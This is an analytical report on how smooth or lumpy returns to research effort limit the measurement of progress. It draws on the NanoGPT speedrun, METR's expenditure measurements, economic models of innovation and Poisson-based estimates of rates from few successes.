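# Smooth and lumpy returns to research effort, and how they limit the measurement of progress

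## What does it mean for returns to research effort to be smooth or lumpy?

Returns to research effort are the gains a research project gets from its inputs, such as hours in a laboratory. Returns are smooth when the gains come in many small steps and lumpy when they come in a few large ones. The chess program Stockfish has smooth returns. Its developers have made a great many small changes, which have added around 50 points a year to its playing strength since 2013, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional spaces, had lumpy returns if one counts only "solved" and "unsolved", because it went unsolved for about a century until Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003.

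AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems, and much of the current interest in returns to research effort comes from wanting to know how much this will speed up progress. The answer depends on how much progress each addition of effort produces. In the simplest model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), progress accelerates by itself only if a 1% improvement in existing algorithms raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1%. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, progress slows down instead. Putting numbers into a model like this requires measuring what a given amount of research effort achieves, which METR tried to do in July 2026 using a public contest.

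### The NanoGPT speedrun

The contest is to train a small language model as fast as possible. It began from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took 45 minutes to train a copy of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to a certain quality. Keller Jordan (2024) gives the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Every entrant uses eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out part of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and 3.28 means that it gives the right token a probability of just under 4% on a typical guess. Entrants may not alter the stream of training or test data, and since early 2025 they may not switch on extra compiler settings. They may change anything else. Because the same program ends at a slightly different loss each time it runs, entrants must submit enough runs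 to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

By April 2026 there had been 82 records and the time was under two minutes. A month later djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reported that three students had reached 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments, beating the previous record by 0.6 seconds.

### Score, expenditure and the curves between them

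The *score* is the number people use to judge progress on a problem. In the speedrun it is training time, and lower is better. For other problems it might be a proved bound, or a 0 that becomes a 1 when somebody finds the proof. *Expenditure* is the total amount spent on the research in dollars, including wages, the use of AI models, and experiments. It includes spending on failed attempts, which can be substantial. Two prolific speedrunners told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work.

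The *returns curve* plots the score against expenditure. Its inverse, the *cost curve*, gives the expenditure needed to reach each score. In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR writes these as *s*(*x*) and its inverse, and defines the cost of a score as the least expenditure that reaches it. This definition matters when the returns curve has a jump. If a project goes from 0 to 70 points in a single jump, 5 points cost as much as 70.

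Economists describe the steepness of a returns curve by its *elasticity*, here the percentage gain in score that goes with a 1% rise in cumulative effort. Suppose the elasticity is a constant 0.5 and a laboratory has spent $1 million so far. Spending another $10,000 raises the score by about 0.5%, and spending another $1 million raises it by about 41%. A curve with constant elasticity is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Over a short stretch, a cruder measure is enough. For the speedrun, METR uses dollars per 1% improvement, which it estimates at about $2,500 of human labour.

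All these figures are slopes, and a slope is not useful when progress comes in steps, because it is zero between steps and infinite at each one. An elasticity is meaningful only when averaging over many steps, or over many attempts at the same problem, produces a smooth curve.

### How big is the biggest step?

A *step* is any improvement in the best score so far. Returns to research effort are *smooth* when there are many steps and each is small compared with the total gain over the observed budget. They are *lumpy* when one step, or a few, make up most of that gain, with long stretches without improvement in between. Even smooth progress comes in steps if one looks closely enough. Stockfish, for example, gets stronger one accepted change at a time. There is no sharp line between smooth and lumpy, but the largest step's share of the total gain is a reasonable measure of where a problem lies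 between them.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), described lumpy progress as progress that comes in "fewer larger packages". He thought that most of the value in innovation comes from many small innovations, in computer science as elsewhere, and that people who expected one AI team to leap far ahead of the rest were assuming that AI progress would be unusually lumpy.

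How lumpy progress looks depends on how people group changes together and on the scale used to measure them. The fifth speedrun record cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, or 32%, but it combined four separate changes to the model. If the contributors had submitted them one by one, progress would look smoother. In Jordan's list, the time fell from 45 minutes to 3.14 over the first 19 records. The first improvement made up about a third of that gain in minutes, but no step made up more than about a seventh of it on a log scale, which measures proportional reductions and so suits a contest where everyone works on the time that is left.

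### Two projects with the same average

Suppose Project A gains 1 point at a time, for every $2,500 spent on average, and Project B gains 70 points at a time, for every $175,000 spent on average. Both projects therefore average one point per $2,500. For simplicity, suppose also that in both projects, each further dollar is as likely as the last to bring the next gain.

After $25,000, Project A has about 10 points, give or take 3, and the chance that it has none is around one in 22,000. Project B has an average of 0.14 finds, so it has an 87% chance (*e*^(−1/7)) of having no points, a 12% chance of having 70, and just under a 1% chance of having 140 or more. Project B also averages 10 points, though it can never have exactly 10.

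So it is important to keep two curves apart. The *expected* returns curve is the average over many attempts, and for A and B it is the same straight line. The *observed* curve is what a single attempt produces. For A the observed curve stays fairly near the line. For B it lies along the bottom of the graph and then leaps far above it. Someone who watches B for $25,000 and tries to work out the price of a point will most likely conclude that the money buys nothing. If they are lucky, they will conclude that a point costs $357 or less, at most a seventh of the true price. No outcome at that budget gives anything close to the right answer. (How fast the error shrinks as successes add up is a matter for the section on estimating a rate.)

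Give both projects more money and the picture changes.

| Budget | Average gain, A or B | Average number of finds, A | Average number of finds, B | Chance that B has nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4 points | 4 | 0.06 | 94% |
| $25,000 | 10 points | 10 | 0.14 | 87% |
| $175,000 | 70 points | 70 | 1 | 37% |
| $10 million | 4,000 points | 4,000 | 57 | practically zero |

At $10,000, Project B is about as lumpy as a project can be. At $10 million, it has produced about 57 finds, each less than 2% of the total, and looks smooth. The problem is the same, but more of it is visible at the larger budget. This happens only if there is always another find to make, whereas a single conjecture, scored as solved or unsolved, has one step at any budget.

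The speedrun's returns also look different up close. One contributor told METR about spending some three days over Christmas trying about 30 ideas. Only one worked, and it cut the time by 3.1%. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the 28 hours of work cost about $4,200. The returns on that budget were as lumpy as Project B's, though the same improvement is one small step among 82 in the whole contest.

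Real attempts at the same problem can have quite different results. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs by AI agents (systems that work on a problem by themselves) on a version of the speedrun where the score is the number of training iterations. Two runs of the same model with the same software ended up about 54 iterations apart after 24 hours. For comparison, GPT-5.5's best run improved on the starting point by 56 iterations in total. The company, which sells computing for AI, usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but the best run's curve lies above the expected curve.

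The gap between the two curves is even wider when only the successes become public. OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that a model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If nine attempts had failed for every one that worked, the cost per success would have been closer to $20,000.

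### What people confuse with lumpiness

*Diminishing returns* means that each further dollar buys less than the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual economic model, in which ideas get harder to find as a field advances and society keeps progress going by spending more on the search. Diminishing returns describe how the expected curve bends, while lumpiness is how far a single attempt strays from that curve, and either can occur without the other. Project B is very lumpy, but its returns don't diminish. A program whose every improvement is a little smaller than the last has diminishing but perfectly smooth returns. A flat stretch at the end of an observed curve looks the same whether the good ideas have run out or the next big one is still to come.

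*Not knowing whether a problem can be solved* is different from not knowing when a project with known odds will succeed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote about problems where people have very little idea of their chances, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory. Project B's odds are known exactly, and if it has found nothing after $100,000, its prospects are as good as they were on the first day. But a long failure to settle the Goldbach conjecture is evidence that the problem is harder than people had hoped.

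In a later post, Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. For example, if a solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $2 million as between $2 million and $4 million, and so on for further doublings, then each doubling of the budget adds the same chance of success. The resulting curve is smooth, but it describes beliefs about the problem. The observed score on a single problem goes from 0 to 1 in one step. In a field with hundreds of such problems, though, the observed number solved can rise in many small steps.

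*Sudden change over calendar time* is probably the easiest of these to mistake for lumpiness, because most records include dates but hardly any include budgets. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. These jumps are measured over calendar time, so they can come from a big idea or from many people joining the field and making many small improvements at once.

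The speedrun seems to have had a jump of the latter kind. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By METR's figures, no record in that period cut the time by more than 8%, so the fall must have taken at least three steps. It is harder to say whether the record barely moved before July because few people were trying. METR estimates effort from the records that contributors submitted, and an earlier METR note on the contest (METR, 2026) had pointed out that these leave out failed ideas. If people worked for months without submitting anything, there would be a long gap between records, but METR's dollar estimates of effort would include hardly any of that work.

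Better tools can produce the same pattern. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expects each new generation of AI models to bring a quick burst of improvements, followed by diminishing returns. Progress plotted by date would then jump with every release, even if each model's returns curve were smooth.

### The condition that METR attaches to its method

The main measurement in this area is METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), which compares human researchers and AI agents on the speedrun to find the budget at which humans become better value. *Expenditure Horizon* lists among its limitations that the method "is most useful for problems which show fairly smooth returns to labor", and that with lumpy returns "both human and agent curves are harder to measure". Its criteria for a good test problem also include "Progress is regular", in contrast to problems that yield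 "occasional breakthroughs after months of effort".

METR judges that the speedrun mostly meets its criteria, and that looks right for progress by humans under the definition above. From record 19 onwards, when most of the ideas were original to the contest, training time fell by 57%, and the largest step accounts for roughly a tenth of that fall in proportional terms. METR also found that the average cost of a 1% improvement was very stable over any long stretch.

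But a long stretch here means about $200,000 of estimated labour, and METR gave each of its agents at most $10,000. At $2,500 per 1%, we would expect a human with $10,000 to improve the time by about 4%. Records since number 19 have improved the time by about 1.3% on average, so 4% is about three steps.

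## Why do some problems give way gradually and others all at once?

Whether a problem gives way gradually or all at once depends partly on how the improvements on it fit together. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one change to the model's layers cut the training time from 7.8 minutes to 7.2, and other contributors have taken off about 1% each by replacing slow Python loops or merging two operations on the graphics chip. Each gain counts even if nobody finds another. Nine-tenths of a proof, by contrast, doesn't settle a conjecture. Luck in finding ideas, scoring rules that hide partial progress, and big inventions that open the way to many small ones also matter. Researchers can see only some of these causes before spending much money.

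### Improvements that add up, and chains that pay at the end

Cunningham describes a clear case of improvements that add up. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent to tune a program that trains a small language model. Over about two days it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, or roughly half a percent per successful change.

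Economists have models of the opposite case. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) describes "multistage" races, in which the first firm to complete every stage of a project wins, and a firm that completes all but one stage earns nothing.

Suppose a project has ten steps that cost $10,000 each on average, and every dollar spent on a step has the same chance of completing it. If the improvements add up, each step brings a tenth of the total gain, but if the steps form a chain, the whole gain arrives when the last one is completed. A second project also costs $100,000 on average but needs only one find.

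| Spent so far | Steps add up: average share of the gain | Chain of ten: chance of success | Single find: chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 50% | 3% | 39% |
| $100,000 | 87% | 54% | 63% |
| $150,000 | 99% | 93% | 78% |

The chain and the single find are equally lumpy, since the score rises in one jump in both. But spending half the average cost gives a 39% chance of making the single find and almost no chance of completing the chain. So even someone who averaged the results of thousands of attempts at the chain would be badly misled if they saw only the first $50,000 of spending on each. The chain's total cost is much easier to predict, though, with a standard deviation of about $32,000, against $100,000 for the single find. A manager who knows that there are ten steps and that the team has finished six can make a decent forecast while the score is still zero.

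Many projects lie somewhere between a sum and a chain. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models progress as an average of the output at many research tasks, giving extra weight to the weakest. Suppose output rises tenfold at half of the tasks. Progress would be 5.5 times as fast with an ordinary average, but only 1.8 times as fast with a harmonic average, which is one of the cases his model covers. In the limiting case, where progress depends only on the weakest task, it wouldn't speed up at all. Once output at the other half also rises tenfold, progress is ten times as fast in every case, so with a stronger bottleneck, more of the gain comes when the last tasks improve.

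People can often check early whether improvements add up by combining two or three and seeing whether the gains remain. They can recognise a chain if they know its steps. In open research nobody knows all the steps, and failure is hard to interpret because the approach may be unsound or the problem may just be hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies a solver who is uncertain about both. Suppose the approach is equally likely to be sound or unsound, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a month's work on a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. After a month without success, the chance that the approach is sound has fallen to 33%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. Wu finds that the best policy in this situation is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned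 ones.

### Luck in the supply of ideas

Progress can be uneven even when every step is the same size, because the steps can come at random times. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), firms compete to make a discovery first, and each firm's completion date is random. More research spending raises the rate *h* at which success arrives, and the chance of having finished by time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*ht*). In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a model of economic growth on similar random arrivals, with each innovation raising productivity by a fixed percentage.

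In models of this kind, chance alone produces droughts and bursts. About 37% of waits are longer than the average, 5% are more than three times the average, and nearly 10% are less than a tenth of it. A run of quick successes may therefore be weak evidence that a field has sped up.

The drawback is that a firm has the same chance of success tomorrow after ten years of failed work as one that started today. Doraszelski thought this unrealistic and let the chance of discovery depend on accumulated knowledge as well as current effort. Success then becomes more likely as the work goes on, at least if knowledge builds up faster than people forget it. The evidence Doraszelski cites is mostly about how firms compete, such as laggards spending more to catch the leader, so it only indirectly supports this view of how discoveries arrive.

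#### Progress as the best draw so far

Unlike the previous two models, the one in Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) explains why waits might get longer as a field matures. Kortum wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment had grown sixfold. In his model, each idea is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques, and it is useful only if it beats the best one so far.

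The central calculation, which Kortum sets out in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), is short. After *n* draws, each of the *n* ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is a new record is 1/*n*. The expected number of records is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*.

This comes to about 5.2 improvements after 100 ideas (counting the first idea as one), 7.5 after 1,000 and 9.8 after 10,000. The 900 ideas after the first 100 bring about 2.3 more improvements, and the next 9,000 also bring about 2.3. Improvements become rarer because the record to beat is higher, even though the researchers are just as good as they were at the start.

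The waits are long. After any number of draws, there is a 50% chance that the same number again will bring no improvement. A team that has tried 1,000 ideas has a 50% chance of finding nothing better in the next 1,000, and a 10% chance of finding nothing better in the next 9,000. An observer might well conclude that the team had run out of ideas or become worse at research.

#### How big the improvements are

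*Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) points out that the distribution ideas come from affects the size of the records but not their expected number. The size depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly very good ideas become rare. In a 2026 talk for the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones compared research to opening doors along a corridor, where most doors lead to a broom closet and a few to a palace. The tail describes how common the palaces are and how large they get.

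If the scores of ideas follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has a fairly thin tail, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. After 10,000 ideas the best scores about 9.8, so the next record adds around 10%. With a normal distribution, whose tail is thinner still, it would add about 6%.

If the scores of ideas follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea scores above *q* is 1/*q*², the best of 100 ideas typically scores about 12, and the best of 10,000 about 120. Each new record is on average twice the previous one, no matter how high that was. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of notes on Kortum's model, gives the average proportional improvement as 1/(*θ* − 1) when the exponent is *θ* instead of 2. An exponent of 11 would give steps of 10% on average.

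So both searches have long waits, but only the heavy-tailed one is likely to have steps that make up a large part of the total gain. This difference again depends on the scale. The logarithm of a Pareto score follows an exponential distribution, so on a log scale the heavy-tailed search looks just like the thin-tailed one.

Economists disagree about which tail fits the real economy. Kortum argued for Pareto, because only a Pareto tail lets a constant number of new patents produce constant percentage growth. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that thin tails can also produce steady growth if people search through combinations of ingredients. *N* ingredients make 2^*N* possible recipes, so the number of draws can grow fast enough to make up for the thin tail. Growth comes from a steady flow of large ideas in Kortum's account and from a rapidly rising flow of small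 ones in Jones's. Jones points out that the numbers of patents and academic papers have risen greatly over time, which supports his account, but patent counts also depend on how readily firms file, so this evidence isn't decisive.

#### Where the search model breaks down

The speedrun is a good test of how far the model applies. Cunningham counted 77 records in a little under two years. If each entry were a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, people would need to try about 10^33 ideas to expect that many records, far more than they could have tried. Entrants instead start from the current best program and change part of it. Kortum's model can allow for something like this, because it covers many products, each with its own record. A training program with dozens of parts, each improving separately, could keep producing records for a long time.

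Researchers also learn where to look. In the simplest version of the model with an exponent of 2, doubling the quality of the best technique cuts the rate of further improvements to a quarter. But *Innovation as a search process* shows that improvements keep arriving at a constant rate if each advance also proportionally raises the quality of the worst ideas people bother to try. The model therefore predicts lengthening waits between improvements only when this learning is too slow to keep up with the best technique.

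It is hard to tell in advance which tail a problem has. Counting past records doesn't help, because the expected count is the same for every tail. The sizes of the records give some evidence, but 10,000 attempts produce only about ten records. A laboratory that logs the score of every failed idea has much more evidence, though it still can't tell from a full log how far future ideas might exceed its current best.

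### Scores that hide partial progress

Sometimes a score jumps even though the underlying work is advancing gradually. Suppose an AI model must write an answer of ten tokens, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 tries. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

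A single cut-off makes this even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, which rises smoothly with the model's scale *s*. If the benchmark result is 1 when *z* is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, it jumps from 0 to 1 at a single scale, though nothing unusual happens to the model there.

This was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which large language models seemed to have and smaller ones to lack entirely. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sharp jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. The dispute was about the returns to larger models, not to research effort, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

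The replies showed that this explanation was only partly right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks using a continuous measure, the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still turned sharply upwards once the model's training loss fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a different reason for jumps. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, using examples of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models at each size differed only in random settings such as starting weights. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. But researchers usually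 train only one model at each size, so they could see anything from a steady rise to a sudden leap.

A similar split appeared in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhao and colleagues scrambled its final layers 80 times and retrained each copy on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 5% of the mix was questions, most copies scored near zero because they couldn't answer in the right format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so pass/fail marking couldn't have caused it. In this report's terms, the expected curve was smooth even though the observed curves were lumpy.

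This may also help explain why broad surveys show so few jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Pooling many models brings the result closer to the expected curve. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps, since others appear in continuous measures during a single training run.

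Researchers could look at the probabilities behind a language model's marks, but a mathematical proof often has no equivalent. Two experts may disagree about whether a new lemma is most of the way to a theorem or a dead end, and they may find out who was right only when somebody finishes the proof. In an interview that Cunningham quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said of AI's work on open problems that "we don't have a way of evaluating partial progress" comparable to judging whether an attempt solved the problem. Some problems have a natural measure of partial progress, such as the proven bounds on gaps between primes, but many don't.

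A pass/fail score is the easiest cause of lumpiness to spot beforehand, because anyone can read the scoring rule. But the rule doesn't show whether the score hides gradual progress.

### Breakthroughs followed by refinement

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr divided inventions into macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, and microinventions, which are small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques. A field that advances through both has stretches of smooth progress separated by sudden jumps. Two older studies of industry found that the jumps did not account for most of the gain.

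Before publishing his 1962 history of innovation in oil refining, John Enos compared how much refiners saved by introducing new processes with how much they saved by improving them afterwards. Introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, and improving them cut costs by 4.5%. At those rates, costs halve in about 46 and 15 years respectively. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Samuel Hollander found that at most of the DuPont rayon plants he studied, minor technical changes together lowered unit costs more than major ones did.

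These findings make industrial progress look smoother than a list of famous inventions suggests. But they depend on giving the refinements credit for their own savings. Nobody could have improved catalytic cracking, a way of breaking heavy oil into petrol, before somebody invented it. If we credit the later savings to the original invention, the history looks very lumpy. I don't think there is a correct way to divide the credit, since the later savings required both the invention and the refinements.

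The speedrun has some of this pattern too. Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that came out of the contest, cut the training time by 21% when it arrived in October 2024. A month later, connecting early layers of the model directly to later ones produced the 8% gain, and Cunningham notes that later records kept building on this change. If such a change also makes other improvements possible, it is worth more than its immediate gain.

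People working on refinements generally know that they are. They have a working process, a list of its faults and a record of how much effort recent fixes took, so they can estimate reasonably well what the next few will bring. Mokyr thought that microinventions respond to economic incentives in a fairly understandable way, while macroinventions mostly don't. A steady record of refinement is therefore a poor guide to when the next breakthrough will come, or to how long the refinements can continue without one.

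## How many successes does it take to estimate a rate of progress?

About 25 successes are enough to estimate a rate of progress with a typical error of 20%, if they arrive at random and are all the same size. This number is the same whether a success costs $2,500 or $175,000, so the budget needed grows in proportion to the cost per success. If successes differ a lot in size, the same accuracy requires more of them, sometimes thousands.

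These results come from the model behind Project A (1 point per $2,500 on average) and Project B (70 points per $175,000). In this model, every dollar is equally likely to produce a step, and steps can differ in size. Let *m* be the average step size, *r* the average rate of progress in points per dollar, and *c* the standard deviation of step size divided by *m*. The value of *c* is 0 if all steps are the same size and 1 if sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small steps are common and large ones increasingly rare.

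### The error formula

Someone who spends *x* dollars and gains *S* points will estimate the rate as *S*/*x*. To see how far off this estimate is likely to be, we can divide the budget into slices so small that two steps almost never fall in the same one. Each slice has a chance *p* of containing a step, so its average gain is *pm*, where *m* is the average gain per step.

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The average square of a step's size is *m*² + (*cm*)², or *m*²(1 + *c*²). The average square of the gain in a slice is *p* times that, because only a fraction *p* of slices contain a step. The square of the slice's average gain is *p*²*m*², which is negligible when *p* is tiny. So the variance for one slice is about *pm*²(1 + *c*²).

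The slices are independent, so their variances add up, as their averages do. If *N* is the expected number of steps in the whole budget, then

average total gain = *Nm*

variance of total gain = *Nm*²(1 + *c*²).

Taking the square root of the variance and dividing by the average gain gives

relative error = √((1 + *c*²)/*N*).

The estimated rate is the total gain divided by a known budget, so it has the same relative error as the total gain. When all steps are equal, this error (one standard deviation) is 1/√*N*, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With 25 expected steps, the estimate falls within 20% of the true rate about 70% of the time.

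The budget follows from this. Spending *x* dollars brings *rx*/*m* steps on average. Putting that in place of *N* and solving for *x* gives the budget needed for a relative error *e*:

*x* = (1 + *c*²)*m*/(*re*²).

For Project A and an error of 20%, this is 1 × $2,500/0.04, or $62,500. For Project B it is 70 times as much.

| Target error | Equal steps needed | Budget for A | Budget for B |
|---|---|---|---|
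| 50% | 4 | $10,000 | $700,000 |
| 20% | 25 | $62,500 | $4.4 million |
| 10% | 100 | $250,000 | $17.5 million |

Running many attempts at Project B in parallel would save time but not money. In this model, 25 attempts at $175,000 each are exactly as informative as one attempt at $4.4 million.

Insurers use the same formula, with claims in place of steps. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* derives it to find how many claims an insurer needs before it can trust a customer group's own record. The actuary F. S. Perryman published the factor 1 + *c*² in 1932, but for decades insurers based their standards on the number of claims and ignored how much the claims varied in size. The usual standard for car insurance was 1,084 claims, which was supposed to put the result within 5% of the true figure 90% of the time. Mayerson, Jones and Bowers, in *On the Credibility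 of the Pure Premium*, checked this against one company's record of 2,116 property damage claims. Those claims had a *c* of about 1.8, which raised the standard to 4,713 claims. With 1,084 claims, the margin was 10.6% instead of 5%. If research steps varied as much as those claims, getting the error down to 20% would take 106 steps instead of 25.

#### Reading the error off a record

Researchers rarely know *c* beforehand, but they can estimate the error from the steps they have seen. They square each step's share of the total gain, add the squares and take the square root. Three equal steps give an error of √(3 × 1/9), or 58%, and a single step gives 100%.

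The error due to chance is at most the square root of the largest step's share of the gain, which is one reason to use that share as a measure of lumpiness. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the largest step since record 19 made up roughly a tenth of the gain on a log scale, so the error is at most about 32%. If all 63 steps had been equal, it would be 13%. At the human rate, $10,000 buys about three steps, so the error would be 58% even if the steps were equal.

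This shortcut is too optimistic when a problem has rare large steps that haven't happened yet. Nobody can tell from a record of twenty small gains that the next one will be larger than all of them combined.

### No successes, or only one

The shortcut also fails when there are no successes, because it puts the rate at zero and gives no error. A better approach is to find which rates would make a lack of successes surprising. If a project expects *N* successes, its chance of having none is exp(−*N*), where exp is the exponential function. At *N* = 3 this is 5%. So after spending *x* dollars without a success, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*x* successes per dollar. Garwood's *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* tabulated limits of this kind in the 1930s, and its entry for zero events is 3.00.

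Drug regulators require companies to use the same rule. If none of the *n* patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the company puts the upper limit on the side effect's risk at 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A small trial gives a high limit however rare the side effect is, so the limit isn't an estimate of the risk.

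Suppose Project B has spent $100,000 and found nothing. Its rate could be as high as 3 finds per $100,000, so a find costs at least $33,000 on average. This record sets no upper limit on the cost. It is consistent with the true figure of $175,000, with $10 million, and with a problem that nobody can solve. Project B would have to spend $525,000 without a find to show that a find costs more than $175,000. Even then, the limit would apply only to finds per dollar, and an observer would need to know that each find was worth 70 points to put a limit on points per dollar.

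A single success leaves the rate of progress very uncertain. When one event has occurred, McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives a 95% confidence interval for the expected number of events from 0.0253 to 5.57, a 220-fold range. If the expected number were 0.0253, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one event, and if it were 5.57, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one.

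The table shows how the range narrows for a project that has spent $175,000 for every find so far.

| Finds | Total spent | 95% range for the average cost of a find | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $175,000 | $31,000 to $6.9 million | 220 |
| 2 | $350,000 | $48,000 to $1.4 million | 30 |
| 5 | $875,000 | $75,000 to $540,000 | 7 |
| 10 | $1.75 million | $95,000 to $365,000 | 4 |
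| 25 | $4.4 million | $119,000 to $270,000 | 2.3 |
| 100 | $17.5 million | $144,000 to $215,000 | 1.5 |

The second and third finds narrow the range of the estimated rate far more than the thirtieth does. Going from one find to two costs another $175,000 and shrinks it from a factor of 220 to a factor of 30.

Insurers combine a customer's small record with the average for similar customers. If their standard is 25 claims and the customer has had *n*, they give the customer's own record a weight of √(*n*/25) and the average the rest. Under this rule, a research project's own record would get a weight of 20% after one find and 40% after four. In research, it is difficult to find a class of similar problems for which somebody has recorded the costs, including those of failures.

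#### Stopping at the first success

The ranges in the table apply when someone fixes the budget in advance. But people often work on a problem until they solve it, and published figures for the cost of solving one problem usually come from such projects.

Suppose a laboratory makes its first find after spending *X* dollars. *X* is a very uncertain but unbiased estimate of the average cost of a find, since it averages out to the true cost over many such projects. The corresponding estimate of the rate, 1/*X* finds per dollar, is biased upward. Most first finds come before the laboratory has spent the average cost, which makes the rate look too high, and nearly one in ten comes so early that the rate looks more than ten times too high. These early finds dominate the long-run average of 1/*X*, which is infinite because the chance of overstating the rate by more than a factor of *k* shrinks only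 about as fast as 1/*k*.

If the laboratory stops at its *n*th success, dividing *n* by the spending overstates the rate by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1) on average. This factor is 2 after two successes, 1.25 after five and 1.04 after 25. Using *n* − 1 in place of *n* removes the bias, but with a single success it gives a useless estimate of zero. The practical remedy is to set a budget beforehand and spend all of it, or to pool many problems and include the money spent on the unsolved ones.

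### Detecting a change of pace

People often care less about the rate itself than about whether it has gone up, for instance since researchers began using AI. Detecting an increase takes more successes than estimating a single rate, because both the old rate and the new one are uncertain.

Suppose researchers spend the same amount in two periods. If the rate of progress hasn't changed, each success is equally likely to fall in either period. If the rate has doubled, two-thirds of the successes should fall in the second. So detecting a doubling is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. *Federated epidemic surveillance* uses Przyborowski and Wilenski's statistical test, which is based on this idea, to spot surges in disease.

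At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling takes about 69 successes, with about 23 in the first period and 46 in the second. Project A could produce that many with $57,500 per period, while Project B would need $4 million per period. In the first period, detecting a 50% rise takes about 78 successes, and detecting a tripling takes only seven or eight.

With five successes in the first period, the test would miss a real doubling about three times in four. So finding "no significant acceleration" in such a record is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Many lists of famous problems are too short for this test. METR counts 13 dated solutions to the mathematician Ben Green's 100 open problems from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, 23 solutions would take more than 12 years.

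When we count successes, *c* drops out, so the variation in their sizes adds no error. But the count wouldn't show an acceleration that came from bigger steps rather than more of them, and contributors who started submitting their improvements one at a time would appear to have sped up.

### When a few successes are worth most of the total

Most evidence on how much research successes vary in size is about money. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, collected eight data sets on inventions and innovations by private firms and universities. The top 10% earned between 48% and 93% of total returns.

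*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) uses data on German patents whose owners had thought each one worth 16,075 marks in fees to keep in force for its full term. Even in this select group, the top tenth of patents held 88% of the value.

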